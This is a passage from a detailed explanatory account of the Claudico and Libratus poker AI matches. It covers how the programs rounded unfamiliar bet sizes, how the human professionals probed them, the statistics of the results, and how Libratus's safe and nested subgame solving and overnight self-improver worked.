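Schnizlein and colleagues proposed choosing between the two neighbouring sizes at random, with the nearer one more likely. The crude opponent lost 2.8 big blinds per hand against this version. A more careful opponent, which bet more with good hands than with bad ones, still won, but its profit fell from 2.7 big blinds per hand to 0.75, the same amount a player loses by folding every hand.

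### Rounding a bet of three quarters of the pot

Claudico used a random rule called the pseudo-harmonic mapping. Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, introduced it in 2013, having found that earlier rules were highly exploitable. Write all bets as fractions of the pot, and suppose that a bet x falls between the studied sizes A and B. The program treats x as A with probability

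f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

and as B the rest of the time.

The one-bet river game shows where the formula comes from. There, the caller should call a bet of x with probability 1/(1 + x), so that a bluff breaks even. Take A = 0.5, B = 1 and x = 0.75. The correct calling rate is 1/1.75, or 57.1%. A program that always rounds down calls as if it faced half the pot, 66.7% of the time. One that always rounds up calls 50% of the time. The mapping gives

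f(0.75) = (0.25 × 1.5) / (0.5 × 1.75) = 3/7,

so the program calls with probability

3/7 × 2/3 + 4/7 × 1/2 = 4/7, or 57.1%.

| How the program treats the bet | Calling rate | Bettor's best reply | Bettor's average, in pots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always as half the pot | 66.7% | Never bluff | 0.75 |
| Always as the whole pot | 50% | Bluff with every losing hand | 0.75 |
| At random, by the mapping | 57.1% | Any bluffing rate does equally well | 0.71 |

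The match holds for any bet x between A and B. The factors (1 + A) and (1 + B) in the mapping's probabilities cancel with the calling rates 1/(1 + A) and 1/(1 + B), leaving exactly 1/(1 + x).

The bettor in the first two rows gains only about 0.04 of the pot compared with the third, and could have averaged 0.75 anyway by making correct pot-sized bets. The larger profits come from using two sizes at once. Suppose a program rounds to the closest size by ratio, with the border at √0.5, or just under 0.71. The bettor can bet the whole pot with winning hands and 0.71 of it with losing ones. The program treats both as pot-sized and calls half the time. A winning hand then earns 1.5 pots on average and a bluff earns 1 − 0.5 × 1.71, or about 0.15, for an overall average of 0.82. A human opponent would soon notice that the smaller bet was always a bluff, but the program's rounding erases the difference.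 With the random mapping, the program calls the smaller bet more often, enough that the bluff earns nothing.

### Why random rounding still fails in longer hands

In the river game the hand ends when the caller calls or folds, so only the average calling rate matters. In full hold'em the hand may continue through several more bets, and a rounding error carries over to all of them.

Suppose the pot is 100 chips and a human bets three quarters of it in each of two successive rounds. The program calls both times. Each bet and call multiplies the real pot by 2.5, so it grows to 625. If the program rounded both bets down to half the pot, it would continue as if the pot were 400. If it rounded both up to the full pot, it would continue as if the pot were 900. Under the pseudo-harmonic mapping, the first happens 18% of the time and the second 33%. In the remaining half, the errors nearly cancel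 and the program works with a pot of 600. The average is close to the real pot, but in any one hand the program must use just one of these three figures to decide whether to call the next bet.

Claudico folded an ace and a four of the same suit in the first betting round because it had rounded down an earlier raise by its opponent. It had put in almost 10,000 of its 20,000 chips but was using a strategy meant for a player who had put in only about 7,000. If the last bet was for all the remaining chips, calling cost 10,000 for a chance at a final pot of 40,000, so Claudico needed to win 25% of the time. With the rounded raise, the call would have cost 13,000 for the same pot, and Claudico would have needed to win 32.5% of the time. The opponent held two nines, against which Claudico would have won about 33% of the time, so calling was clearly right with the actual bets but a close decision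 with the rounded raise.

In another hand, Claudico held a king and a ten, which gave it the highest available pair and a good chance of a flush. After putting in about three quarters of its chips, it folded to an all-in bet, although by the same arithmetic it needed to win only 12.5% of the time to justify calling. Earlier in the hand, the opponent had made a raise slightly smaller than the smallest one on Claudico's list. The mapping had about a 3% chance of treating this raise as a call, and it did so here. From then on, Claudico played as if far fewer chips were at stake.

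Treating a raise as a call also makes a program's estimate of the opponent's cards less accurate. People usually raise and call with different hands, and Claudico's stored response to a call suits the hands an opponent would call with. A program that makes this mistake therefore misjudges both how much it must pay to continue and its chance of winning.

After the match, Polk went through the logs of both hands with Ganzfried and agreed that the folds would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size Claudico assumed. Ganzfried thought such errors were individually unlikely but became a serious liability against people who knew about them and provoked them on purpose. The humans could not see which way the program had rounded in a given hand, so they could not time their next bet to match. They did not need to, as long as the odd bet sizes made money on average and the program never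 adapted.

Folding the ace and four against two nines cost Claudico roughly 0.33 × 40,000 − 10,000, or 3,200 chips. One mistake of that size in every 350 hands would account for the humans' entire winning margin. Nobody has published a count of such mistakes, so the share of the margin that came from rounding is unknown. Polk seems to have considered the rounding Claudico's biggest weakness.

### What the developers could repair

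Claudico already had a partial remedy. When a hand reached the river, it stopped using the stored strategy and computed a new one for the rest of that hand, starting from the actual size of the pot. This computation also caused the long pauses on the last card that annoyed the players. Polk thought the river was the strongest part of Claudico's game. But the calculation still estimated the opponent's cards by assuming that both sides had followed the stored strategy up to that point, so the estimate could be wrong even though the pot size was correct. The remedy also could not have prevented the two folds, which both happened before the river.

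The humans won less in the second half of the match than in the first. Polk was 400,368 chips ahead after a week and finished 213,671 ahead, so he lost almost 190,000 in the second week. Sandholm credited improvements to Claudico's strategy. He may be right, but Polk's individual score includes the luck that duplicate play would have removed, and the developers had not solved the rounding problem in the earlier betting rounds.

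Adding more bet sizes to the list would have made the gaps smaller, but each one would also have enlarged the abstraction, whose size was limited by the computer's time and memory. Some of the University of Alberta's programs instead made a bet to bring the real pot back in line with the stored one. Ganzfried objected that this forces the program to make a bet it would otherwise avoid. He saw more promise in extending real-time calculation to the earlier rounds. Carnegie Mellon's Libratus, which played professionals in 2017, computed a fresh response to unfamiliar bets from the third betting round onwards. In the first two rounds, where both of Claudico's rounding errors had arisen, it generally still rounded such bets, but to a denser list of sizes.

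## Libratus, 2017: four professionals share their findings each night

Jason Les and Dong Kim, who had both played Claudico, returned to the Rivers Casino on 11 January 2017 to face its successor, Libratus. Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou joined them. All four specialised in two-player no-limit hold'em. In *Upping the Ante*, Spice quotes the professional Phil Galfond as saying each of them would beat him "decisively". Betting sites made the humans 4-to-1 favourites. Over 20 days and 120,000 hands, the four lost a combined 1,766,250 chips, or 147 mbb/game, and each finished behind.

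The blinds and starting chips were the same as in 2015, and the organisers again used duplicate play. Each player had to play two tables at once to get through about 1,500 hands a day.

### What the players could see

At the end of each day, the developers gave the players a log of every hand Libratus had held. In a later interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Noam Brown called this "golden information". He estimated that in ordinary play an opponent sees the cards in perhaps a third of hands. At 6,000 hands a day, the log therefore increased the number of hands the players could study from roughly 2,000 to 6,000.

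The additional hands also included some that opponents don't normally see, such as the hands Libratus had folded and the bluffs that had succeeded. A player who suspects that a program folds too many good hands against a certain raise cannot check this from the hands shown at the end, because folded hands are not shown, but the professionals could look them up in the log.

The log recorded what Libratus did, but not the probabilities behind its choices. Libratus acted first as the dealer about 3,000 times a day. In that many hands, an ace and a king of different suits turn up about 27 times and a pair of aces about 14 times. Estimating a probability to within ten percentage points can take 96 observations, so the team needed three or four days of logs to learn how Libratus mixed its first actions with the ace and king, and a week for the pair of aces.

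The match did not allow for the heads-up display that online professionals normally use, software that shows running statistics on an opponent, such as how often the opponent folds to a raise. In *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017), McAulay said that without the numbers a player could not tell a real change from paranoia: "Is it folding less? We were never sure." The team's rule was to play on until the evening, look at the sample, and then change the plan. McAulay said the delay cost them a lot of money.

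In *Science AMA Series*, an online question session, Sandholm and Brown (2017) said the rules let the humans look for patterns in how long Libratus took to act, while Libratus could not use the humans' timing. Libratus often paused to calculate after the fourth shared card, but the calculation covered every hand it could have held, so the length of the pause should have revealed little about its actual cards. Libratus worked only from the humans' bets and ignored their cards, even when they showed them.

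### The humans narrow the gap

The professionals began by playing their normal game. Libratus won the first three days, but the humans recovered about 40,000 chips on the fourth and were nearly level after the sixth. "We were feeling really confident!" Les recalled. The table combines scores from The Verge, IBTimes UK's *Is man or machine better at poker?* and other reports of the match.

| Point in the match | Libratus's lead (chips) |
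|---|---|
| End of day 1 | 74,488 |
| After 23,340 hands, around day 4 | 159,288 |
| End of day 6 | about 50,000 |
| Start of the third week | about 750,000 |
| End of day 16 | 1,194,402 |
| End of day 20 | 1,766,250 |

The final result makes it possible to estimate how much of the recovery was luck. Brown and Sandholm give a P value of 0.0002, which puts the result about 3.7 standard errors above zero. The standard error was therefore about 40 mbb/game, and the standard deviation of a single hand about 14 big blinds. Over a day of 6,000 hands, luck typically moves the team's score by about 108,000 chips in either direction. Libratus won an average of only 88,000 chips a day. Even if its edge had stayed constant throughout, the humans would have won about one day in five.

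Between the 23,340th hand and the end of day six, the humans won back about 109,000 chips in roughly 12,700 hands. Luck typically swings the result by about 158,000 chips over that many hands, so this stretch alone does not show that they were playing better than Libratus.

The contrast with the rest of the match is harder to dismiss. Libratus won only 14 mbb/game in the first six days, compared with 204 in the other 14 days. If its true edge had never changed, luck would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence in one way, because day six was the humans' best moment and a dividing line picked after seeing the scores will tend to produce a contrast. It understates the evidence in another, because it treats all hands as independent and so ignores the luck that duplicate play removed. The humans may well have done better in the first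 week than later, but the scores cannot show whether that was because they had found a weakness.

Individual scores were an even poorer guide. By the same estimate, a player losing at the average rate had about a one-in-three chance of winning on a given day. Live Science reports that at least one of the four was ahead at the end of each day. This would happen on most days by luck, and a player who had just tried something new could easily take such a win as confirmation that it worked.

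### Reraising almost every hand

On the night after the sixth day, the team settled on an aggressive plan based on the logs. In the first betting round, the big blind counts as the first bet, a raise as the second, and a reraise as the third, so a reraise is called a three-bet. Players usually three-bet with strong hands and a limited number of bluffs. The team decided to three-bet with nearly every hand, using one particular bet size. Les said they "had a reason to believe" that the size would work well against the program.

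The plan would make sense if Libratus folded too often to that size. Suppose Libratus raises to 250 chips and a human who has already posted the big blind of 100 reraises to 1,000. The human is risking another 900 to win the 350 already in the pot. If Libratus folds more than 72% of the time (900/1,250), the reraise makes money with any two cards, even if the human never wins after a call. The threshold is lower in practice because weak hands sometimes improve.

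When Libratus does not fold often enough, the human ends up playing weak cards in a large pot. In two-player hold'em, the reraiser must also act first in every later round, which is a disadvantage. The program can profit from this without detecting the human's strategy, as long as its usual response to the reraise is sound.

All four players followed the plan on day seven and lost heavily. Kim called it a "crazy strategy we would never do online". He and Les also thought they had been unlucky, and at least one large pot fits that view. According to Pittsburgh Magazine's *Inside the Ultimate Man vs. Machine Poker Match in Pittsburgh*, Les held a flush that day when Libratus bet all its chips and showed a straight flush. But Brown, who knew how the program worked, told Card Player that he did not think the weakness had ever existed. He put the team's reraising rate at 80% of hands and attributed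 their belief to "noise in their data".

Even good players could make this mistake. Suppose the team had tried ten reraise sizes 300 times each during the first six days, and all ten were equally good. With a standard deviation of 14 big blinds per hand, the average result for each size has a standard error of 0.8 big blinds per hand. The size with the best results would look, on average, about 1.2 big blinds per hand better than it was, which is an enormous edge in poker. The real spread would probably be wider because reraised pots are larger than average. The logs reduced this problem only if the players counted folds and checked which hands Libratus had folded, instead of adding up chips.

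The early aggression may have had a second purpose. *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports that the players made more aggressive moves early in the hand as the match went on. Sandholm thought they wanted to avoid the later rounds, where Libratus calculated its strategy live. A reraise ends the hand early if Libratus folds, but if it calls, the players reach the later rounds with more chips at stake.

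### A real weakness in the opening bets

The team's other main discovery was a genuine weakness. Brown told Card Player that the players had noticed Libratus responding badly when the first raise in a hand was a particular size. The developers had known about these weaknesses but had not expected them to matter. Brown said they "turned out to be a fairly substantial hole". In the first betting round, Libratus still rounded unfamiliar bets to a nearby size on its stored list, as Claudico had.

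The players probably got this one right because they had far more data on it. A human was the dealer in about 3,000 hands a day and could open any of them with any bet size. If all four used the same size for a whole day, they could measure Libratus's folding rate against it to within two percentage points. They had less data on reraises because they could reraise only after Libratus had raised, and would normally do so with only some of their hands.

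Coordination also had a drawback that the players did not know about. Each night, Libratus chose up to three opening bet sizes to study, partly by how often the team had used them. By agreeing on one unusual size, the four collected evidence about it faster, but also made Libratus more likely to have a better response by the next day.

Kim told Aupperlee, in *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world*, that the team was "literally one step behind Libratus every day". Whenever they thought they had found a weakness, he said, either they had been wrong or the program had repaired it. The two cases are hard to tell apart from the score, because the pattern stops winning whether the players' luck ran out or the program fixed a real weakness. To find out which had happened, the team would have had to compare Libratus's response to the same bet on different days, using a few hundred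 examples from each.

Some of the players also wrongly suspected that Libratus used a different strategy against each of them, and others wrongly suspected that it was adapting to their style during play. In 2015, Les knew that Claudico would not adjust to a trick that worked, so the team could keep using it. Against Libratus, the players did not know how long a discovery would keep working, which made it harder to decide how many chips to risk testing it.

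By the halfway point, Kim had nearly conceded. Nautilus quotes him saying it felt like playing somebody "who was cheating, like it could see my cards". He added that he was not accusing the program of anything.

### Many bet sizes and very large bets

The humans tested how Libratus responded to their bets, but they also had to interpret the bets it made. After the first day, Les told The Verge that Libratus's play before the shared cards came varied widely, mixing small bets, calls and very large bets. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold* quotes Kim as saying in an online question session that human players usually have one or two bet sizes, while Libratus had "maybe 10 or 15". From the third betting round onwards, Libratus also shifted all its bet sizes up or down by a random amount, up to 8%, that changed each hand.

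This left the players with fewer examples of each bet size. If estimating the share of bluffs at one bet size takes 96 examples, a player needs about 200 to study an opponent who uses two sizes and more than 1,400 to study one who uses 15. The random shifts also made it harder to decide which bets to group together.

Sandholm and Brown said Libratus's bets ranged from a tenth of the pot to 20 times the pot. Les told GeekWire that it would bet 250% or 500% of the pot, or $19,000 into a pot of about $2,000. Few strong humans made such overbets (bets larger than the pot), partly because they associated them with bad players.

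The one-bet river game shows why overbets can be correct. If the caller calls a bet of x times the pot at the correct rate of 1/(1 + x), bluffs break even and a winning hand collects the pot plus an average of x/(1 + x) from calls. Since half the hands are winners, the bettor averages

½ × (1 + x/(1 + x)).

| Bet size | Caller should call | Bluffs among all bets | Bettor's average, in pots |
|---|---|---|---|
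| The pot | 50% | 33% | 0.75 |
| 2.5 times the pot | 29% | 42% | 0.86 |
| 5 times the pot | 17% | 45% | 0.92 |
| 9.5 times the pot | 10% | 48% | 0.95 |

A larger bet lets the bettor bluff more often and earn more. In real poker, though, the caller sometimes holds a very strong hand too, which limits how often a huge bet makes sense. Sandholm told Live Science that overbets suit the strongest and weakest hands. Brown said a human might have the second-best possible hand, face a bet of all the chips into a small pot, and sit there for five minutes.

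Libratus also chose its bluffs more carefully than Claudico, which had ignored card removal, the effect of a player's own cards on what the opponent can hold. Card Player gives the example of holding the ace of spades and a low heart when three of the five shared cards are spades. An opponent could normally have any of 45 pairs of spades, and the nine containing the ace make the best possible hand. Libratus holding the ace rules out all nine. An opponent should call a bet of 9.5 times the pot with only about one hand in ten, so removing the very best hands makes a call noticeably less likely.

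A program that got this balance wrong would have been very vulnerable. If 58% of those bets were bluffs instead of 48%, each call would earn an average of about two pots. The players had the log of Libratus's cards, so they could count the bluffs, but in their accounts of the match they describe no successful way of attacking the overbets and treat them as something to copy. Brown said that one of the main lessons the players took away was to overbet more, although, according to Aupperlee, they doubted that a human could reproduce Libratus's mixture of plays.

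### The result and the prize money

Brown and Sandholm point out that their P value treats the hands as independent, although both the program and the humans changed their play during the match. They still consider the margin unambiguous. Doug Polk, who had played Claudico, called the result "an absolute beatdown" and said the humans had lost at about 2.5 times Claudico's rate. That ratio roughly fits the total chips lost, but per hand the humans lost at about 1.6 times Claudico's rate.

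The players competed for $200,000. The organisers guaranteed each player $20,000 and divided the remaining $120,000 according to how much better each did than the worst-placed human. The last column of the table gives each player's total prize if the organisers divided the $120,000 in exact proportion to that lead in chips. The figure for Kim agrees with the first prize of about $75,000 that Aupperlee reports.

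| Player | Result (chips) | mbb/game | Estimated prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | −85,649 | −29 | $74,300 |
| McAulay | −277,657 | −93 | $61,200 |
| Chou | −522,857 | −174 | $44,400 |
| Les | −880,087 | −293 | $20,000 |

The individual results still include luck, which cancels only when the two results in a duplicate pair are combined. Kim's loss in particular is far too small to show that he was a weaker player than Libratus.

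The prize rule gave the players no financial reason to share a discovery with the whole team. If Kim had found a flaw worth 100,000 chips to anyone who used it, and all four players had used it, each would have stayed the same distance ahead of last place and won the same prize. If he had kept it to himself, he would have gained about $3,500 at McAulay's and Chou's expense. If he had shared it only with Les and both had used it, he would have gained about $7,000, because his lead over Les would have stayed the same while McAulay's and Chou's leads each shrank by 100,000 chips, leaving Kim with a bigger share of the total.

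The players worked together anyway. Brown described them as "studying and strategizing together throughout the event", and they committed to a joint plan on the day of reraising. A player might still have kept a small discovery quiet, but nothing suggests that this happened often enough to explain the defeat.

Under this rule, joint experiments also put little prize money at risk. If a shared plan failed, all four players would probably lose about the same number of chips, and their prizes would barely change. They therefore had less reason to avoid a wild idea than if they had been playing for their own money. This could have led them to test more strategies, and also to persist with a bad one for a whole day.

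### Fatigue and motivation

Michael Bowling, whose Alberta group had just announced a rival program called DeepStack, accepted that Libratus had faced stronger players than DeepStack had. But New Equipment Digest's *AI Dominance No Bluff; Beats World's Best Poker Players* reports that he questioned whether humans could be at their best under the match conditions. Play started at 11 a.m. and ended between 7 and 11 p.m., and the players then studied the logs. Les told Pittsburgh Magazine in the first week that it was the hardest thing he had ever done. Near the end, Kim said he had been upset and had made "a lot of big mistakes" the day before.

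Tiredness probably made the defeat larger. The results from the last few days are the least reliable, because the players knew they could not win as a team and mainly wanted to finish. But Libratus was already 1,194,402 chips ahead before the final four days, after about 96,000 hands. That is 124 mbb/game, or about 2.7 standard errors above zero, so its win does not depend on those last days.

The early results give less information about how rested players would have done, because the 95% range for Libratus's true edge over the first six days runs from about −131 to +159 mbb/game. That range includes both a small human advantage and the edge Libratus showed over the whole match. The humans who beat Claudico had also played 1,500 hands a day, although that match was a week shorter.

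The payouts give some support to the objection about motivation. By the end, an extra 100 chips, the size of the big blind, was worth less than $4 to Kim, a small stake for a leading professional. Les could earn nothing more unless he overtook Chou. Sandholm replied in Live Science that the players were professionals who fought "to the bitter end" and studied hard every night. Kim's behaviour fits that description. After the penultimate day he was still counting how far he was from breaking even against Libratus, and said he had just halved his deficit.

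## How Libratus responded to unfamiliar bet sizes

Libratus normally rounded unfamiliar bet sizes only in the first two rounds. From the third round on, it computed a new strategy that accounted for the human's exact bet. Overnight, it worked out responses to some of the bet sizes from those early rounds that it had been rounding.

### The stored strategy

Libratus began each hand with a strategy, called the blueprint, that its developers had computed before the match. Most of the blueprint's bet sizes were those that earlier programs had used most often in an annual computer poker competition, but an optimisation algorithm chose the sizes for the first few actions of a hand. *Libratus*, a short conference paper by Brown and Sandholm, adds that the blueprint allowed more bet sizes for the opponent than for the program. Libratus could do without some of its own bets, but it could not control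 which sizes a human would choose.

In the first two rounds, the blueprint treated every possible hand separately. In the third, it sorted 55 million combinations of private and shared cards into 2.5 million groups, and in the fourth, it sorted 2.4 billion into 1.25 million groups, or about 1,900 per group. Libratus used these coarser later sections only to estimate how much each hand was worth when the third round began, and never played by them.

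A poor strategy can still give a good estimate of a game's value. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, tested this on a shortened form of hold'em that ends after the second betting round. They solved an abstraction 0.02% of the size of the full game. A perfect opponent could beat the resulting strategy for one seat by 112 mbb/game and the strategy for the other by 21. The abstraction still gave a value of 35 mbb/game for the better seat, close to the true value of about 37.

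### Why a program cannot solve the end of a hand on its own

Researchers call the rest of a poker hand a subgame. The best strategy for it depends on what the opponent could have earned by playing differently earlier in the hand. A chess program, by contrast, can analyse an endgame without knowing how the players reached it.

Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a coin that only the first player sees. That player can sell the coin, which earns 0.50 on average if it landed heads and loses 0.50 on average if it landed tails, or play on and let the second player guess how it landed. The first player loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong. The second player should guess heads 25% of the time and tails 75%. Playing on is then worth as much as selling, whichever way the coin landed, and the first player averages zero. If the sale values for heads and tails were swapped, the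 best guessing rates would be swapped too. The second player therefore cannot work out how to guess without knowing what the first player would have earned by selling.

Suppose the second player starts with a flawed stored strategy of guessing heads half the time, guessing tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise giving up and paying the first player 1. The stored strategy is also based on the assumption that the first player plays on with three quarters of heads and half of tails. Unsafe subgame solving treats this assumption as a fact. Under it, 60% of the coins in play show heads, so the second player should always guess heads. The first player can then sell every head, play on with every tail, and average 0.75.

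Safe subgame solving does not make this assumption about the first player. It adds a choice at the start of the subgame, creating an "augmented subgame". After seeing the coin, the first player can enter the subgame or take a fixed payment equal to what playing on was worth against the stored strategy. The payment is 0 for heads and 0.50 for tails. The second player then looks for the guessing rates that leave the first player furthest below the payment for both heads and tails.

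| Second player's strategy | Guesses heads | Value of playing on with heads | Value of playing on with tails | First player's best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored strategy | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | 100% | −1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Safe solving | 62.5% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Best possible | 25% | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

Unsafe solving made the stored strategy worse, while safe solving improved it. The safe result was still much worse than the best possible one because the payments came from a flawed strategy. The same calculation would have produced the best strategy if the payments had been 0.50 for heads and −0.50 for tails, which are their values under the best strategy.

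### The augmented subgame in poker

With four shared cards on the table, an opponent could hold any of 1,128 pairs of cards. Libratus took an estimated value for each pair from the blueprint and used it as the payment for that pair. The augmented subgame deals the opponent a hand, then deals Libratus one based on how likely its own strategy was to reach this point with each hand. The opponent then either takes the payment or plays on.

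The solving algorithm adjusts both sides' strategies over many iterations. If a draft of Libratus's strategy folds too often, some of the opponent's hands earn more by playing on than by taking the payment. The simulated opponent starts playing on with those hands, and the algorithm corrects the draft in response. This moves the draft towards a strategy against which no opposing hand earns more than its value in the blueprint.

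Earlier safe methods set the payments at the most each hand could earn against the stored strategy. This guaranteed that the new strategy would be no more exploitable than the old one, but it made the program too cautious. Libratus instead used estimates of what each hand would be worth if both sides played well.

Brown and Sandholm proved a limit on how much wrong estimates of hand values can raise exploitability. They compared the strategy that safe solving produces with the least exploitable strategy Libratus could have reached by changing only its play in the subgames. If the estimated value of every hand against that ideal strategy is off by at most Δ, the exploitability of the strategy from safe solving is at most 2Δ higher.

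In the coin game, suppose the estimates are 0.40 for heads and −0.40 for tails, so each is wrong by 0.10. The second player then guesses heads 30% of the time, and the first player can average 0.05. The theorem allows a loss of up to 0.20.

The theorem does not give a figure for Libratus, because nobody knows Δ for full no-limit hold'em. It also leaves out mistakes in the first two rounds, since the ideal strategy contains the same ones. Those rounds also affect Δ, because rounding an early bet makes the estimated values for the rest of the hand slightly wrong.

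Libratus also relaxed its defence against hands that an opponent should not have. A player dealt a two and a seven of different suits, the worst starting hand, should fold at once. A player who stays in has already given up some money, so Libratus could let that hand earn a little more later without making the mistake profitable. This allowed it to defend better against likelier hands. In *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros*, Sandholm gives the example of a human whose error costs $372. The program can give back up to that amount without ending up worse off.

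Libratus made one unsafe calculation when a hand first reached the third round, and every later calculation in that hand was safe. Brown and Sandholm explain that the unsafe method often works well in practice and needs less stored information. Carnegie Mellon University's claim, in its announcement after the match, that the live calculation ensured late changes could only improve the strategy was therefore too strong.

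The unsafe step assumed that the human had followed the blueprint for the first two rounds. The professionals broke this assumption badly on day seven, when they reraised with about 80% of their hands. Libratus would have greatly overestimated the strength of their cards. In principle, a human could profit from that, for example by bluffing more in the third round. But the professionals did not know about the unsafe step, and they lost heavily that day.

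### A new calculation for every bet

When a human player bet in the third or fourth round, Libratus solved the rest of the hand again with the exact bet size included. Researchers call this nested subgame solving because each new subgame lies inside the previous one.

Suppose Libratus has values for bets of 100 and 200 chips, and the human bets 150. For each hand the human might hold, Libratus takes the value of whichever of those two bets would have been better, then looks for a response that makes betting 150 worth no more than that. If the estimates are accurate, the human gains nothing by choosing an unusual size. Unlike Claudico, Libratus also uses the actual pot size for the rest of the hand.

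To measure the benefit, Brown and Sandholm returned to the shortened form of hold'em. They allowed bets of half, three quarters or all of the pot, with at most one bet in the first round and three in the second. The program had no stored response to the three-quarter bet. It either rounded such bets with the pseudo-harmonic mapping, the random rule Claudico used, or computed a new strategy for the rest of the hand. They then calculated how much a perfect opponent could win against each method.

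| Response to the missing bet size | Exploitability (mbb/game) |
|---|---|
| Rounding | 1,465 |
| Nested unsafe solving | 148 |
| Nested safe solving | 119 |

In the one-bet river game, rounding a three-quarter bet by this rule produced exactly the right calling rate. In the longer game, the opponent could use the missing size several times in one hand, and the exploitability was almost twice the 750 mbb/game that a player loses in full hold'em by folding every hand.

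The gap between 148 and 119 comes mostly from where each method started its calculation, rather than from safety itself. The unsafe method had to start before the unfamiliar bet, because the stored strategy gave no probability for a bet it did not contain. The safe method could start just after the bet, which left a smaller problem to solve. When Brown and Sandholm made the safe method start from the earlier point, its exploitability was 149, practically the same as for unsafe solving.

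Starting from the earlier point also takes far more computation. If an opponent opened a hand with an unlisted bet, the program would have to solve the entire game again. In full hold'em, even starting after an opening bet would have left too much to solve. To finish in time, Libratus would have had to group hands together, losing the detail that the blueprint already had in those rounds.

A separate test shows more clearly why safety matters. Brown and Sandholm used three small poker games with no unfamiliar bets and solved the last betting round once, when play reached it. The figures give exploitability in mbb/game.

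| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored strategy only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe solving | 5.51 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe solving | 22.6 | 9.84 | 72.6 |

Unsafe solving did best in the small game but made the program almost ten times as exploitable in the large one. A more accurate blueprint does not prevent this. Unsafe solving had an exploitability of 397 with a blueprint that sorted the second-round hands into 30,000 groups, but only 38 in the same game with a cruder blueprint of 2,000 groups. These tests therefore cannot show whether the single unsafe step in Libratus was harmless.

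These figures all assume a perfect opponent and come from games far smaller than the one the professionals played. Even so, 119 mbb/game is more than the humans won from Claudico, so nested solving greatly reduced the weakness but did not remove it.

Matches against Baby Tartanian8, another Carnegie Mellon program and the winner of the 2016 computer competition, give some idea of the value of nested solving in full hold'em. Libratus lost by 8 mbb/game (margin of error 15) when it played only from its blueprint, and won by 63 (margin of error 28) when it used nested solving. The improvement of about 70 mbb/game combines the benefits of responding to exact bet sizes and of distinguishing more finely between hands, and the results don't show how much each contributed.

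The developers also tried removing actions that the blueprint took very rarely, which raised its result to a win of 18 mbb/game, with a margin of 21. Such actions are often left over from a calculation that has not fully converged. But removing them makes a program more predictable and exploitable, so it may hurt against an opponent that studies the program every night, although it helps against one that never adapts. The full version of Libratus left out this step in the last two rounds.

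### Random changes to Libratus's own bets

Libratus could shift its bet sizes at random by up to 8% because it built a new model during each hand. It picked the shift at the first live calculation and kept it until the hand ended. With 1,000 chips in the pot, a half-pot bet could be anything from 460 to 540 chips. Because the shift was random, opponents could learn nothing about Libratus's cards from its size.

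Brown and Sandholm say the purpose is to force opponents to keep adapting to new sizes, but the correct response changes only slightly. In the one-bet river game, a player should call a pot-sized bet 50% of the time, a bet 8% smaller 52% of the time and a bet 8% larger 48% of the time. A human who called all three equally often would lose little.

The shifts caused more trouble for players who searched the logs for repeated bets, but those players could still sort bets into groups if the basic sizes were far enough apart. If Libratus had used ten sizes from a tenth of the pot to 20 times the pot, each 1.8 times the one before, shifts of 8% would not have made them overlap. The developers did not publish a test of how much the shifts helped.

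### The overnight repairs

The developers had listed enough early bet sizes to keep the rounding errors small, and a component called the self-improver reduced them further during the match.

After each day's play, the self-improver counted how often the four humans together had used each first-round bet size. It scored each size by that count and by its distance from the nearest size in the blueprint. Overnight, it computed responses to the three highest-scoring sizes, the number that the available computers could typically handle in 24 hours. If a calculation had converged by the morning, Libratus added the new size and the response to its blueprint, and from then on used that response against bets of that size or close to it.

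Suppose the score were the number of uses multiplied by the distance. If the humans used a bet size 2,000 times and it was 1% away from a listed size, it would score 20. A size they used 300 times that was 15% away would score 45 and take priority.

The self-improver computed some responses assuming that the opponent could also choose a standard bet size, and so might divide hands between the two sizes. It computed others assuming that the new size was the only bet available. This second kind could do badly against a player who saved the new size for strong hands, so Libratus used it only if the opponent bet that size most of the time. This was a limited form of exploitation. Sandholm and Brown said in their online question session that the program "doesn't look at statistics of its opponent", but the self-improver did keep count of bet sizes.

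Otherwise, the repairs filled gaps in Libratus's own strategy rather than targeting anybody's mistakes. They would have worked equally well against other opponents, so they avoided most of the risk of exploiting an opponent.

### Used sizes or exploited weaknesses?

The developers' descriptions of the self-improver differ. In Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, Sandholm said that an algorithm had analysed the holes the professionals had "identified and exploited" and patched the top three each night. He told Eadicicco (2017), in *This Researcher Programmed the Perfect Poker-Playing Computer*, that the program could determine which holes had been "the biggest and the most frequently exploited". Brown and Sandholm use similar wording in their summary of the program, but their detailed account gives the rule based on use and distance.

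That rule relies on frequency and distance, which are at best proxies for how often the humans exploited a weakness and how large it was. It does not measure how much they won. The abstract of the *Science* paper more cautiously refers to "potential weaknesses" that opponents had identified.

It makes sense to leave winnings out, because a program that ranked holes by chips lost would mostly be ranking them by luck. If the humans opened 3,000 hands with the same size, luck alone would give their average result a standard error of about 0.26 big blinds per hand, or 260 mbb/game. The program could count bets and measure their distance from the listed sizes without this error.

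The professionals could use a bet size without exploiting a weakness in Libratus. If the reraise size they used on day seven was far from the listed ones, the published rule would have made it a leading candidate for repair, even if Libratus had no weakness there. The professionals could then have seen Libratus respond differently the next day and concluded that it had repaired a real weakness.

The rule also missed some weaknesses that the humans might have exploited. It looked for bet sizes far from those in the blueprint, so it could not detect a poor response to a size the blueprint already included. The self-improver also added no sizes for the second betting round, where Libratus kept rounding unfamiliar bets to nearby sizes throughout the match.

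At three repairs a night, Libratus could make at most 57 over the 19 nights between playing days. A team that knew this could have opened with 12 unusual bet sizes in rotation, spaced too far apart for one repair to cover two, and Libratus would have needed at least four nights to repair them all. The humans would still have had about 250 examples of each size a day, enough to estimate Libratus's folding rate to within about six percentage points.

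### The suspicion of tinkering

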